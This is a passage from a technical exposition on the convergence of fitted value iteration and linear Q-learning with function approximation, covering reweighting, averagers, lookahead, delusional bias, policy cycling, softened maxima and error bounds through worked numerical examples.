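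The general guarantee covers only small errors in the weights. If every weight is within a fraction ε of its correct value, the contraction factor is multiplied by at most √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)). With γ = β = 0.95, this bound keeps the contraction factor below one only for ε up to about 2.6%. In the two-state problem, however, the weight on x₁ could be seven times too high without causing divergence.

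The experiments support the theory most clearly where the weights were exact. In an adaptation of Baird's seven-state problem, the weighted method's error kept falling quickly even as the data-collecting policy moved further from the evaluated one, while the unweighted method slowed down. The second setting used randomly generated problems with 100 states and four actions, and a five-feature class that contained Q^π but was not complete. On these problems, unweighted iteration diverged at high discount factors and weighted iteration did not.

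The third experiment had to estimate the weights. It used a version of CartPole, the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with 25,000 transitions per dataset and γ = β = 0.98. Over 50 datasets, weighting reduced the mean error in the policy's estimated value from 6.000 to 5.148, about 14%, and gave the better estimate in 44 of them. The gain is modest, but the two policies were fairly similar. Both methods solved for their fixed points directly rather than iterating, so the experiment compares only their accuracy and can't show divergence.

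Weighting reduces the effective sample size. In the two-state case the weights are 0.05 for x₁ and 1.95 for x₂, so 1,000 transitions give about as much information as 526 equally weighted ones. In harder problems a few transitions may carry almost all the weight, and the sampling error in the bound grows with the square root of the largest weight. Raising β improves the contraction but can make the weights more extreme. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest raising the estimated weights to a power below one, which makes them more even but no longer exactly aligned with the policy.

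### Fits that average

Another way to remove the mismatch is to choose a fitting step that is non-expansive in the sup norm, where T already contracts. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for a wide class of such methods, now known as averagers. An averager computes the value of each state as a weighted average of the targets at some sample states z₁, …, z_n:

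(Lf)(s) = Σ_i λ_i(s) f(z_i)

The weights λ_i(s) are non-negative, add up to 1, and don't depend on the targets. If two sets of targets differ by at most c at every sample state, their weighted averages also differ by at most c, so L is non-expansive and LT contracts by γ. This argument doesn't depend on how the data are weighted, and it also applies when T takes the best action, because T still contracts in the sup norm.

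Stachurski shows that many familiar methods qualify. Nearest-neighbour methods average the targets at the closest sample states. Kernel methods average all the targets, giving more weight to nearby ones. Linear interpolation between grid points also qualifies, as does a kind of smooth spline that preserves monotonicity and concavity. Preserving them is useful in economics, where value functions often have these properties.

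Gordon noticed that an approximate algorithm of this type is an exact algorithm for a different problem. To see why, keep only the values v_i at the sample states. One round of the iteration computes

v_i ← max_a Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | z_i, a) [ r + γ Σ_j λ_j(s′) v_j ]

The λ_j(s′) are non-negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The formula is exact value iteration in a problem whose only states are the sample states. In that problem, an agent that would have landed in s′ jumps instead to sample state z_j with probability λ_j(s′). With one nearest neighbour, for example, the agent always jumps to the closest sample state. Stachurski describes this as a way of discretizing a continuous problem. It is more flexible than the common procedure of building a discrete model and then solving it, because the grid can change between rounds.

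In the two-state example, the least-squares weights at x₂ add up to 1.2, so they can't be interpreted as probabilities. The update then acts as if the discount factor were 1.2γ.

State aggregation, which gives all the states in a group the same value, is also an averager if the group's new value is an average of its members' targets. Let e be the largest difference in V⋆ between two states in the same group. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that the iteration's limit is within e/(1 − γ) of V⋆ in every state, and that the greedy policy for that limit loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ)² relative to the optimal policy. If V⋆ is in the class, e is zero and the limit is exact, so realizability is enough for these methods even where completeness fails. Averaging then leaves V⋆ unchanged, so it is the only fixed point of the combined map, which is a contraction.

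When e isn't zero, the method converges reliably to the solution of the altered problem, which may be far from the original solution. For example, x₁ and x₂ have true values 10 and 20 when their rewards are −9 and 1 and γ = 0.95. If they are grouped together and their targets are averaged equally, the update for the group's value c is c ← 0.95c − 4, and c converges to −80. In the altered problem, the agent jumps back to x₁ half of the time and receives a reward of −9 whenever it does. Using only the target at x₂ would give c = 20.

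The policy bound is even looser, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example that attains it. In terms of rewards, state 1 gives 0 forever, state 2 gives −c once and leads to state 1, and state 4 gives c once and leads to state 3. In state 3 the agent can move to state 1 for a reward of 0 or stay for a reward of −38c per step. The optimal values of states 1 to 4 are 0, −c, 0 and c. Suppose the algorithm groups states 1 and 2, groups states 3 and 4, and uses only the targets at states 2 and 4. At γ = 0.95 it values the first group at −20c and the second at 20c, as if the rewards at states 2 and 4 repeated forever. Moving and staying then both have an estimated value of −19c. An agent that breaks the tie by staying receives −38c at every step, for a discounted total of −760c.

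The choice of which states to sample can therefore matter a great deal, even though the algorithm converges for every choice. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy tested this on the video game Tetris, using one value for each combination of wall height and number of holes. A hand-written player that used the same two features cleared 31 rows per game on average. Aggregated value iteration cleared about 32 when it sampled the states that the hand-written player visited, and 11 when it sampled artificial walls. The discount factor was 0.9999, which makes the policy bound about 200 million times e, far too loose to tell us much about either score.

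Linear classes can have the same protection if the fit matches the targets exactly at a few representative states. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy require the features of every other state to be a linear combination of the representatives' features, with coefficients whose absolute values sum to less than 1/γ. In the two-state class, x₂ is a suitable representative because x₁'s feature is half of x₂'s, and each round multiplies w by γ. If x₁ is the representative instead, the coefficient for x₂ is 2, and the iteration diverges when γ is above one half.

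*Convergent Fitted Value Iteration with Linear Function Approximation* (Lizotte, 2011) keeps least squares but requires the regression to be non-expansive in the sup norm. For a linear fit, this means the absolute values of the weights on the targets sum to at most 1 at every state. This allows a wider class of fits than averagers, because the weights may be negative. The algorithm finds the solution by adding violated constraints one at a time.

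A non-expansive fit guarantees convergence, but the limit is right only if the fit also leaves functions in the class unchanged. In the two-state example, dividing every least-squares fit by 1.2 makes the weights at x₂ add up to 1. With rewards of −9 and 1, the iteration then converges to w = −23.3 instead of the correct 10, because the division changes even a perfect estimate. The only non-expansive fit that preserves the functions in this class ignores x₁ and matches x₂, and with it the iteration converges to 10.

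Averagers may need a large function class to be accurate. An averager only interpolates, so its estimates stay within the range of its targets. *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* points out that the number of sample states it needs may grow exponentially with the dimension of the state. With ten sample values per dimension, a six-dimensional state needs a million sample states. The paper looks for a class that keeps some of the compactness of linear fits while limiting how much errors can grow between rounds.

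### Several Bellman updates before each fit

A program can also leave the class and the weighting alone and apply the Bellman operator m times before each fit:

f_{k+1} = Π T^m f_k

Each application shrinks the sup norm by γ, while the fit can raise it by at most some factor δ, the largest total of the absolute weights that it puts on the targets at any one state. The combination therefore contracts if δγ^m < 1, which holds for

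m > log δ / log(1/γ)

In the two-state example δ is 1.2, and m updates turn (w, 2w) into 2γ^m w at both states. The fit then gives w′ = 1.2γ^m w, so the bound is exact. At γ = 0.95, the factor 1.2γ^m is 1.029 after three updates and 0.977 after four. The number of updates needed to bring it below 1 rises as γ approaches 1, to 19 at γ = 0.99 and 183 at γ = 0.999.

*The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) analyses this idea for programs that also improve their policy, as in chess and Go, where the rules give an exact model. Some of the algorithm's updates come from searching H steps ahead to choose a policy, and the rest come from following that policy for m steps. The condition becomes m + H − 1 > log δ / log(1/γ), and the paper extends the two-state example to show that the iteration can diverge without it.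 With gradient steps in place of the exact fit, the paper's sufficient condition has 2δ instead of δ. That raises the requirement in the two-state case from 4 updates to 18, and each round also needs enough gradient steps.

The number of updates required grows only with the logarithm of δ, so even a bad fitting step can be offset. With γ = 0.95, δ = 100 requires 90 updates. Extra updates can also improve the answer. In Bertsekas's undiscounted chain of 50 states, ordinary fitted iteration settles on a slope of +0.96. Making 50 updates before the first fit would reach the end of the chain from every state, so the targets would be the true values and the first fit would return the best slope, −0.94. As m grows, fitted iteration approaches ordinary regression on complete returns, for which realizability is enough.

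Without a model, the program has to build the targets from recorded sequences of m steps, adding up m discounted rewards before it uses its own estimate. Longer sequences carry more noise. The last column of this table gives the variance of the target at γ = 0.95 if each reward has independent noise of variance 1:

| Updates per fit, m | Two-state factor | Variance from reward noise |
|---|---|---|
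| 1 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 0.718 | 6.58 |
| 20 | 0.430 | 8.94 |

Off-policy data increase the amount of data needed much further, because every action after the first must be one that the evaluated policy would take. If the evaluated policy is deterministic and the data-collecting policy agrees with it half of the time, one recorded sequence in eight is usable for m = 4, and about one in 260,000 is usable for the 19 updates that the two-state example needs at γ = 0.99.

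## What changes when the update chooses the best action?

A program that evaluates a fixed policy can restore convergence by weighting its data to match how often that policy visits each state and action. When the update takes the best action, there are no fixed frequencies to match, because the greedy policy changes with the estimates, and so do the states and actions it visits.

When the Bellman update chooses the best action, it need not be a contraction in any weighted L2 norm. Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state, and the data give action 1 a weight of d and action 2 a weight of 1 − d. The estimates (x, 0) and (0, 0), with x > 0, differ by dx² in squared weighted L2 norm. After the update they differ by γx at both actions, so the squared norm of the difference is γ²x². The update therefore shrinks this difference only if d > γ². By the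 same argument, it shrinks the difference between (0, x) and (0, 0) only if 1 − d > γ². Both conditions cannot hold once γ is above about 0.71. Value iteration with a table still converges here because the update is a contraction in the sup norm, but the L2 proof that works for a fixed policy fails under every weighting.

The exact test for linear classes also fails, because the matrix that multiplies the error now depends on the greedy policy and can change from round to round. Lim and Lee (2025) point out in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* that a spectral radius below one for every policy is not enough. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) both have a spectral radius of zero. Either one alone removes any error in two rounds, but alternating between them multiplies part of the error by 4 every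 two rounds. A sufficient condition for convergence is that all the matrices shrink the error in the same norm.

### One state with two solutions, or none

A fixed point of the fitted iteration satisfies the projected Bellman equation, f = ΠTf. Q⋆ is a solution if F contains it, because neither the update nor the fit changes it, but there may be other solutions.

Let the two actions have rewards of −9 and 1, with γ = 0.95, and let F contain the functions that give them the values w and 2w. Always taking action 2 is worth 20, and taking action 1 once before that is worth −9 + 19 = 10, so w = 10 is exactly right. With equal weights on the actions, the fitted update is

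w′ = 1.14w − 1.4 if w ≥ 0

w′ = 0.57w − 1.4 if w < 0

The first line is the same update that diverged when it evaluated a fixed policy in the two-state example. Here it pushes w away from 10. If w starts above 10, it grows without limit. If w starts below 10, it falls until it passes zero. Action 1 then becomes the greedy choice, so the second line applies and w converges to −3.26.

A program that starts from zero therefore converges, but to a policy that takes action 1 forever and earns −180 instead of 20. This happens even though the class contains the correct value function and the data are perfect. The program fails because the class is not complete, meaning that it lacks the Bellman image of at least one of its functions. With a complete class, the only fixed point would be the correct one.

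If both rewards are 1, the equation has no solution. The update becomes 1.14w + 0.6 for w ≥ 0 and 0.57w + 0.6 for w < 0, so w grows without limit from every starting value. The true values are both 20, and F does not contain this pair.

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, prove a general version for classes with one weight and non-negative features, when a fixed policy collects the data. If the slope of the update for positive w is below one, there is a single solution and it attracts the iterates. If the slope is above one, there are two solutions when the average of feature times reward is negative, and none when it is positive. (Their proposition as printed has these last two signs the wrong way round, but their numerical example agrees with the version here.)

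### Cycling between policies

When an agent learns while it acts, its data come from its current policy, so the weighting of those data changes whenever the policy does. Gordon observed in 1996 that Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next, can switch between policies forever. In 2000, de Farias and Van Roy showed that approximate value iteration can do the same and may have no fixed point.

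Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, give three small examples. From the start, an agent goes left through states B and D or right through C and E, and then the process ends. Going left earns a total of 0 and going right earns 2, without discounting. The class has one number for B and E together and another for C and D together. Each round fits these numbers to the true values of the states that the current policy visits, then switches to the greedy policy. The three versions differ only in when the rewards arrive along each path:

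| True values of B, D, C, E | Estimates for (B and E), (C and D) after going left | Estimates after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1: right looks better | 3, 2: left looks better | Cycles forever |
| 0, −1, 2, −1 | 0, −1: left looks better | −1, 2: right looks better | Keeps either policy |
| 0, −1, 2, 3 | 0, −1: left looks better | 3, 2: left looks better | Always ends with left |

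In every version, the function class can evaluate either path exactly, but not both at once. Data from the path the agent is visiting also determine the estimates for the other path.

This failure doesn't require a missing Bellman image, since the fits use true values and no Bellman update. Young and Sutton prove that approximate value iteration has the same fixed points in these examples. They also ran Q-learning 30 times on each example. It oscillated on the first and reached two different answers on the second. On the third, it first moved towards the better policy but always ended with the worse one.

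Fixing the weights stops the cycling, though it may not improve the policy. With equal weights on the four states in the first version, fitted value iteration converges to 4/3 for B and E and 2/3 for C and D, so the agent makes the worse choice and goes left. In *Approximate policy iteration*, Bertsekas (2011) likewise finds that policies can oscillate when each evaluation solves a projected equation, but not when it uses aggregation with fixed averaging weights. He suggests that oscillation may explain some poor results on Tetris.

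A policy that changes smoothly with the estimates also avoids endless switching. De Farias and Van Roy proved that a fixed point then exists. In the first version, an agent that goes each way half the time estimates 1.5 for both next states, so its policy stays the same. This policy earns 1 on average, half the maximum.

### Divergence without bootstrapping

For a fixed policy, fitting complete returns is safe because the target doesn't depend on the estimates. *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (Fairbank and Alonso, 2012) shows that fitting them can diverge when the agent acts greedily, because each weight change alters the agent's actions and therefore the returns being fitted.

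In their problem, an agent starts at position 0 and twice chooses how far to move. Each move has a penalty of 0.01 times its square, and the agent's final position has a penalty equal to its square, so the best plan is to stay put. The estimated value at each step is a quadratic function of position with a fixed curvature and an adjustable slope, and the slopes are fixed combinations of two weights. These functions can't represent the true values, because their curvature at the last step is 0.01 and the true curvature is 1.

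Fairbank and Alonso first analysed an algorithm that fits the slope of the value function instead of its level. For small steps, the algorithm's two weights follow a linear system. Fairbank and Alonso proved that when the targets use the current estimates, the system's eigenvalues are 45 ± 45i, which have positive real parts. When the targets use complete trajectories, the eigenvalues are also positive, with different constants. The weights therefore move away from the optimal plan in both cases.

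They then ran TD(0) and TD(1) with the same constants, adding a little random noise to the actions. The weights of TD(1) diverged, while those of TD(0) spiralled outwards into a cycle. Both results come from simulations rather than proofs. Without the noise, both methods converged to a suboptimal policy. TD(1) fits complete returns, so its targets contain no estimates, and its divergence can't come from a Bellman image missing from the function class.

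### Delusional bias

The maximum causes another problem when the function class restricts which policies the agent can follow. The update picks the best action separately at each next state, as if any combination of choices were possible. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, use the term delusional bias for targets that depend on choices no greedy policy in the class can make together.

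One example has four states in a row and no discounting. The action "continue" moves to the next state, or pays 2 in state 4. The action "stop" ends the process, except in state 1, where it pays 0.3 and leads to state 4 with probability 0.1. The estimated value of continuing is 0.8θ₁ in states 1 and 2 and −θ₁ in states 3 and 4. The estimated value of stopping is θ₂ in states 1 and 4 and zero in states 2 and 3. A greedy agent continues in state 2 only if θ₁ is positive and in state 3 only if θ₁ is negative, so no choice of θ₁ and θ₂ gives a greedy policy that continues through all four states to collect the 2.

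The best policy that the class allows stops in state 1 and continues in state 4, for a value of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, but Q-learning doesn't find it. When θ₁ is negative, the estimated value of continuing from state 3 is high, so the target for continuing from state 2 is also high. Moving the estimate towards that target raises θ₁, which lowers the estimated value of continuing from state 3 and therefore the target. With half of the actions chosen at random, the weights settle near (−0.235, 0.279). The greedy policy then stops in states 1 and 4 and has a value of only 0.3.

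Lu and colleagues also construct cases where delusional bias makes the updates diverge and removing it restores convergence. In another example, training with a discount factor of 0 gives a better policy than training with 1, even though they score both policies without discounting.

Lu and colleagues' remedy keeps several values for each state-action pair and stores with each value the set of weights whose greedy policy makes the choices that produced it. An update discards a value if no weights remain in its set. In the example, the value of 2 for continuing from state 3 requires a negative θ₁, so it can't support continuing in state 2. This version of value iteration finds the best policy in the class, and for linear classes it runs in polynomial time. But it stores an entry for every state-action pair, so for larger problems they offer only heuristics.

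More accurate value functions don't prevent delusion, which can occur even when a table stores every value exactly, if something else restricts the policies. The error arises because the maximum can combine action choices that no single available policy can make, not because the Bellman update falls outside the function class. If the class is complete and contains Q⋆, this mismatch doesn't occur at the solution, since the greedy policy for Q⋆ is optimal.

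### Linear Q-learning can stay bounded

For a long time it was unclear whether the projected Bellman equation for control had a solution outside special cases. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) showed that it does for Q-learning with "optimistic" training, in which the agent mostly takes the actions that currently look best. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights of linear Q-learning stay bounded under this kind of training.

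The result depends on how the agent collects data. It takes a random action a small fraction ε of the time. Otherwise, it chooses each action with probability proportional to

exp(κ₀ Q(s, a) / ‖w‖)

where ‖w‖ is the size of the weight vector (for ‖w‖ below 1, the division is dropped). Once the weights are large, the policy depends only on their direction. If κ₀ is large too, the policy is close to greedy, so the data nearly match the policy that the maximum assumes. This is close to the on-policy case, in which fitted updates contract, so large weights shrink.

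Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, add a rate at which the average squared size of the weights falls to a bounded level. Their result doesn't require completeness or changes to the algorithm, but ε must be small enough and κ₀ large enough. The theorem doesn't establish which policy the agent ends up with or whether the weights converge.

In the one-state example, w can stay bounded and still converge to the wrong value. If the agent takes the greedy action 95% of the time, and each round weights the actions by how often the agent takes them, the slope of the update is 0.962 for positive w and 0.867 for negative w, so w can't diverge. It converges to the correct value of 10 from any positive start, but to −55.4 from any negative start, where the agent takes action 1 almost all the time and loses 9 at each step.

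Mehta and Meyn construct a similar case with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75. One of their two features is Q⋆ itself, so weights of (1, 0) are exactly right. The other is the optimal Q-function of a problem with different rewards. Those rewards match the real ones for the actions that are greedy under this second function, and differ for the other two state-action pairs. While the agent follows that greedy policy, it sees only rewards that are the same in both problems, so weights of (0, 1) are also a solution. Both solutions attract nearby weights. The second policy has values of −6.56 and −3.68 in the two states, compared with −2.92 and −1.92 for the optimal policy.

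A little exploration shifts the second solution to (0.0076, 0.9942) but does not remove it. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from a point between the two solutions, and the runs split about equally between them. They suggest training several times and keeping the best policy. Choosing actions uniformly at random removes the wrong solution here, but it does not always help. In the one-state example, uniform data make the iterates move away from the correct solution.

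Exploration can also change the number of solutions. Lim and Lee describe a one-state problem with γ = 0.99 and rewards of 0.5 and 0.48, in which the equation has no solution, one or several, depending on ε. In another, with rewards of −0.1 and −0.78, raising ε above about 0.1 adds a solution whose greedy policy is optimal, but Q-learning can't converge to this solution because it repels the iterates.

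Limiting the targets can also keep Q-learning stable. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2023) shows that linear Q-learning is stable for any data policy that explores enough if the algorithm freezes the targets for many steps and clips the next-state values to the range that true values can take. Its accuracy is still limited when the linear functions cannot represent the Bellman images. The error bound includes the worst error in fitting a clipped function's Bellman image, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

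### Softening the maximum

The greedy policy can switch after an arbitrarily small change in the estimates. Soft fitted Q-iteration replaces the maximum with a smooth function:

V_τ(s) = τ log Σ_a π₀(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/τ )

Here π₀ is a fixed reference policy and τ > 0 is a temperature. As τ falls, V_τ moves from the average action value under π₀ towards the maximum. For two actions that are equally likely under π₀ and have values of 1 and 0, V_τ is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.93 at τ = 0.1. V_τ is the maximum, over all policies, of the expected action value minus τ times the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π₀, a measure of how much the two differ. With a uniform π₀, this is entropy regularisation, up to a constant. The soft policy that achieves the maximum chooses action a with probability proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

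Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, use this smoothness to extend their weighting method from evaluation to control. The derivative of V_τ with respect to Q(s, a) is the soft policy's probability of taking a. Near the soft optimum, the fixed point of the soft Bellman operator, an update therefore turns a small error into γ times its average under the soft-optimal policy, just as an update evaluating that policy would. Weighting the regression by the policy's discounted occupancy makes fitted updates contract locally by a factor of about √γ.

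The soft-optimal policy is unknown, so the program computes the weights from its current estimate and reuses them for several regressions. This works if the estimate is already close enough. A smaller τ requires a closer estimate, because the effect of an error on the policy grows with the error divided by τ.

Annealing provides the good starting point. At a high enough temperature, the soft policy stays close to π₀ whatever the estimates are, and the weighted update contracts over the whole class, up to approximation error. The program then lowers the temperature in stages, starting each stage from the previous result. With two actions and a uniform π₀, changing τ by Δ moves the soft optimum by at most γ log 2/(1 − γ) · Δ, or 13.2Δ at γ = 0.95, so small enough steps keep each start close enough to the next solution for the updates to reach it. To reach Q⋆ itself, the program switches to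 the ordinary maximum at a small positive temperature and recomputes the weights after every update.

The convergence theorem makes several assumptions:

- F is convex, as in the theorem for a fixed policy, and compact in the sup norm.
- A small average error in F implies a small largest error. For bounded linear classes this holds if the reference data determine every weight.
- F contains the soft optimum at the final temperature. At earlier temperatures it need only contain a close approximation.
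- For the switch to the ordinary maximum, F also contains Q⋆, and states where the two best actions are nearly tied are rare.
- With finite data, the data cover every state-action pair that the weights require, and the estimated weights are accurate enough.

The condition on earlier temperatures matters because realizability at the end of the path isn't enough. In the one-state example, F contains Q⋆, but at high temperatures the soft optimum tends to −85 and −75, and F contains nothing close to those values. Weighted fitting settles near w = −9.7, and w stays negative as the temperature falls, so the program ends with the worse action.

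Van der Laan and Kallus tested weighting and annealing on two small random problems with incomplete function classes that contained all the target solutions. In a six-state problem, fitting with the data's own weights multiplied errors by −1.19 per round near the solution, and the estimates ended up alternating between two functions. Occupancy weights brought the factor to 0.95. With 20,000 transitions, iteration with occupancy weights came close to the solution on every dataset, while iteration with the data's own weights never did.

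In a ten-state problem, weighted iteration failed from 190 of 4,096 starting points when it began at the final temperature of 0.03, but it succeeded from all of them when it annealed the temperature in four stages from 0.8. With estimated weights and 20,000 transitions, annealing raised the success rate from 6% to 100%. Unweighted iteration succeeded every time on this problem without annealing, so in this case annealing mainly repaired a weakness of the weighted method.

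A third experiment used a continuous task modelled on CartPole, with 25,000 transitions per dataset. Weighting with annealing gave 5.0 points more discounted return than annealing alone, and did better on 29 of 30 datasets. Weighting without annealing did 1.85 points worse than no weighting. The gains also depended on raising the estimated weights to a power below one. On 100 further datasets, a power of 0.2 gained 5.1 points and a power of 0.5 gained 6.9, while the raw weights that the theory calls for lost 16.2.

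## How large is the error when the updates are only slightly misfitted?

The convergence results so far require a complete class, a special weighting or a fit that averages. Most practical classes meet none of these conditions exactly, but a rich class may be nearly complete, so that each fit is close to the Bellman image without matching it. The iteration may then never converge, but we can still bound how far the estimates are from the optimal value function and how much worse the greedy policy is than the optimal one.

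### Adding up the misfits

Suppose that in every round the fitted function f_{k+1} differs from the Bellman image Tf_k by at most ε in any state. The update shrinks the old error by the factor γ, and the fit adds at most ε:

‖f_{k+1} − V⋆‖ ≤ γ ‖f_k − V⋆‖ + ε

After many rounds the error is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), plus a remainder that tends to zero. A greedy policy for estimates within e of V⋆ loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ), so in the long run the greedy policy loses at most

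2γε/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from misfits accumulating over the rounds, and the other from the agent following a flawed policy forever. Munos (2007) proves the same bound for Q-functions in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*.

With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the policy loses at most 1.8 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 76, which is uninformative because no value exceeds 20. For rewards in this range, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss whenever ε is above (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is only 0.026 at γ = 0.95.

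A known example shows that the loss can get close to the bound. Number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 gives a reward of 0 forever. In any other state i, the agent can move to state i − 1 for a reward of 0, or stay for a reward of −2ε(γ + γ² + … + γ^(i−1)). Moving is always the best choice, so every state's true value is zero. Suppose the estimates start at zero, and the fit in round k is too low by ε at state k, too high by ε at state k + 1 and exact elsewhere. After k rounds, the estimated values of staying and moving in state k + 1 are equal. An agent that breaks the tie by staying gets the negative reward at every step, and for large k its total loss approaches 2γε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.026, this limit is about 19.8. Adding 1 to every reward puts the rewards between 0 and 1 without changing any of the choices, so the agent can lose nearly all of the maximum possible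 total of 20.

The errors in that example keep moving along the chain, so the iteration never converges. Munos points out that if the iteration does converge, its limit f differs from its own Bellman image by at most ε, and the greedy policy then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In the cases above, this lowers the bound from 76 to 4 and from 1.8 to 0.2.

### Why this does not contradict divergence

The basic bound seems to rule out the divergence in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example. But it assumes one ε that holds in every round, and no such ε exists there. The Bellman image of (w, 2w) is (2γw, 2γw) and the least-squares fit is (1.2γw, 2.4γw), so the fit misses by 0.8γ|w| at x₁. At γ = 0.95 the misfit is 0.76 in the first round, when w = 1, and 10.4 after 20 rounds. Parr (2024), in *Value Function Approximation*, a set of lecture slides, makes the same point: a constant bound on each step's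 error keeps the total error in check, but the premise is false for this example. (The slides give the growth factor as 1.2 at γ = 0.9. It is 1.08.)

When misfits grow with the estimates, it is better to measure them relative to the current error. If each fit adds at most a fraction η of that error, a round multiplies the error by at most γ + η, and the iteration converges whenever η is below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95 the condition requires a relative misfit below 5%, but the two-state example has 38%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the same example converges at γ = 0.8 with a relative misfit of 32%, above the limit of 20%.

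### What clipping changes

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, true values lie between 0 and V_max = 1/(1 − γ), so a program can clip each fitted value to that range. Applying the Bellman update to a clipped function gives values in the same range, so clipping never moves a fit further from its target. Clipping also keeps the estimates bounded, and it guarantees that some ε exists because two numbers in the range differ by at most V_max.

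They can still be as wrong as the range allows. Take the two-state example with rewards of −9 and 1 and γ = 0.95, where the true values are 10 and 20 and any possible value lies between −180 and 20. Without clipping, the update was w′ = 1.14w − 1.4. With clipping, the next weight depends only on the clipped estimate v at x₂:

w′ = 0.57v − 1.4

If w starts above 10, clipping sets v to 20, and the next weight is 10, which is correct. If w starts below 10, it falls until v reaches −180, and the iteration then stays at w = −104, with clipped estimates of −104 and −180. Clipping prevents divergence, but in this second case the iteration converges to an estimate at x₂ that is off by 200, the full width of the range.

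### The inherent Bellman error

The basic bound needs an ε that can be stated before running the algorithm. The inherent Bellman error provides this ε. It is the largest distance from F to the Bellman image of any function in F. If the fitting step finds the nearest member of F in the same norm, the error in each round is at most this distance. Fitting in a different norm can give a larger error. In the two-state example, the best sup-norm fit to the Bellman image has an error of ⅔γ|w|, while least squares has an error of 0.8γ|w| at x₁. The supremum over w is infinite in both cases.

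Rawat's substitute, the smallest value of ‖f − Tf‖ over f in F, does not bound the misfits, because fitted iteration may never reach the function that attains that value.

Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, based their analysis on the inherent Bellman error because it explains why fitting can fail even when F contains V⋆. They write that this error is infinite in both Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example and Baird's. That is correct for Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example, but the function class in the seven-state version of Baird's is complete, so its inherent Bellman error is zero.

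### From the worst state to the average state

Least squares makes the average misfit small, but the misfit in a rare state can still be large. With a million equally weighted states, the largest misfit can be 1,000 times the L2 norm, so using the L2 norm to limit the largest misfit would make the basic bound too loose to be useful.

Munos avoids the substitution by following each misfit through the transitions. Let e_k = Tf_k − f_{k+1} be the misfit in round k, and let P_π h be the expected value of h at the next state under policy π. Since the best action does at least as well as the optimal policy's action, Tf_k ≥ T^{π⋆} f_k, and therefore in every state

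V⋆ − f_{k+1} ≤ γ P_{π⋆}(V⋆ − f_k) + e_k

The greedy policy for f_k gives a matching lower bound. Applying these inequalities repeatedly shows that, after m more rounds, a misfit counts with weight γ^m, averaged over the states that the optimal policy or a sequence of greedy policies reaches in m steps. A misfit in a state that no such policy reaches from the starting states adds no error.

To bound these averages, compare the states a policy reaches with the states in the data. Suppose a policy's distribution d over states satisfies d(s) ≤ C ν(s) everywhere. Then

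Σ_s d(s)|e(s)| ≤ √( Σ_s d(s) e(s)² ) ≤ √C ‖e‖_ν

so the average misfit along the policy's path is at most √C times the misfit on the data. The number C is a coverage coefficient, also called a concentrability coefficient. Let ρ be the distribution of starting states, and let c(m) be the largest value of d(s)/ν(s) over all states and all distributions d that some sequence of m policies can produce from ρ. Munos combines these into one number,

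C = (1 − γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^(m−1) c(m)

which is a weighted average, because the weights add up to 1. If every misfit has a ν-weighted L2 norm of at most ε, the greedy policy's loss, as a root mean square over starting states, is eventually at most

2γ/(1 − γ)² · √C · ε

This bound has the same form as the basic one, but it uses a weaker norm and has an extra factor of √C. When ρ and ν are uniform over S states, C ranges from 1, if every policy permutes the states, to S, if some policy sends them all to the same state. C is infinite if a policy can reach a state that the data never include. In the two-state example C is only 2, but the misfits are unbounded.

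Munos illustrates the gain from bounding average error on a row of S states. Each end state gives a reward of 1 forever. In between, the agent tries to move left or right, and stays put one time in ten. The function class contains the linear functions of position, and when the iteration starts from zero, every fit is a constant. The best constant in the sup norm misses by ½ at the ends, while the L2 misfit is about √(2/S). The coverage coefficient is at most 18.1 at γ = 0.9, however long the row is. The largest possible loss is 10. With a million states, the average-error bound is 1.08 and the sup-norm bound is 90. With a thousand states, the average-error bound is 34, which exceeds the maximum, so the bound is useful only when the badly fitted states are rare enough.

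Coverage of states is also much easier to achieve than coverage of whole sequences of actions. Jiang and Xie describe a problem with one state and two actions, with data collected by choosing between the actions at random. To judge a policy that always takes the same action, a method that reweights complete sequences of 20 steps needs weights of up to 2²⁰, about a million. The largest ratio for state-action pairs is 2, whatever the length of the sequence.

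Taking the maximum of d/ν over states can still exaggerate the problem. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári) replaces the maximum with the average of the squared ratio over the data. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in a state that makes up 0.01% of the data, and otherwise matches the data closely. The largest ratio is 100, but the average squared ratio is about 2, so the factor in front of the misfit falls from 10 to 1.4.

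### The bound for a finite amount of data

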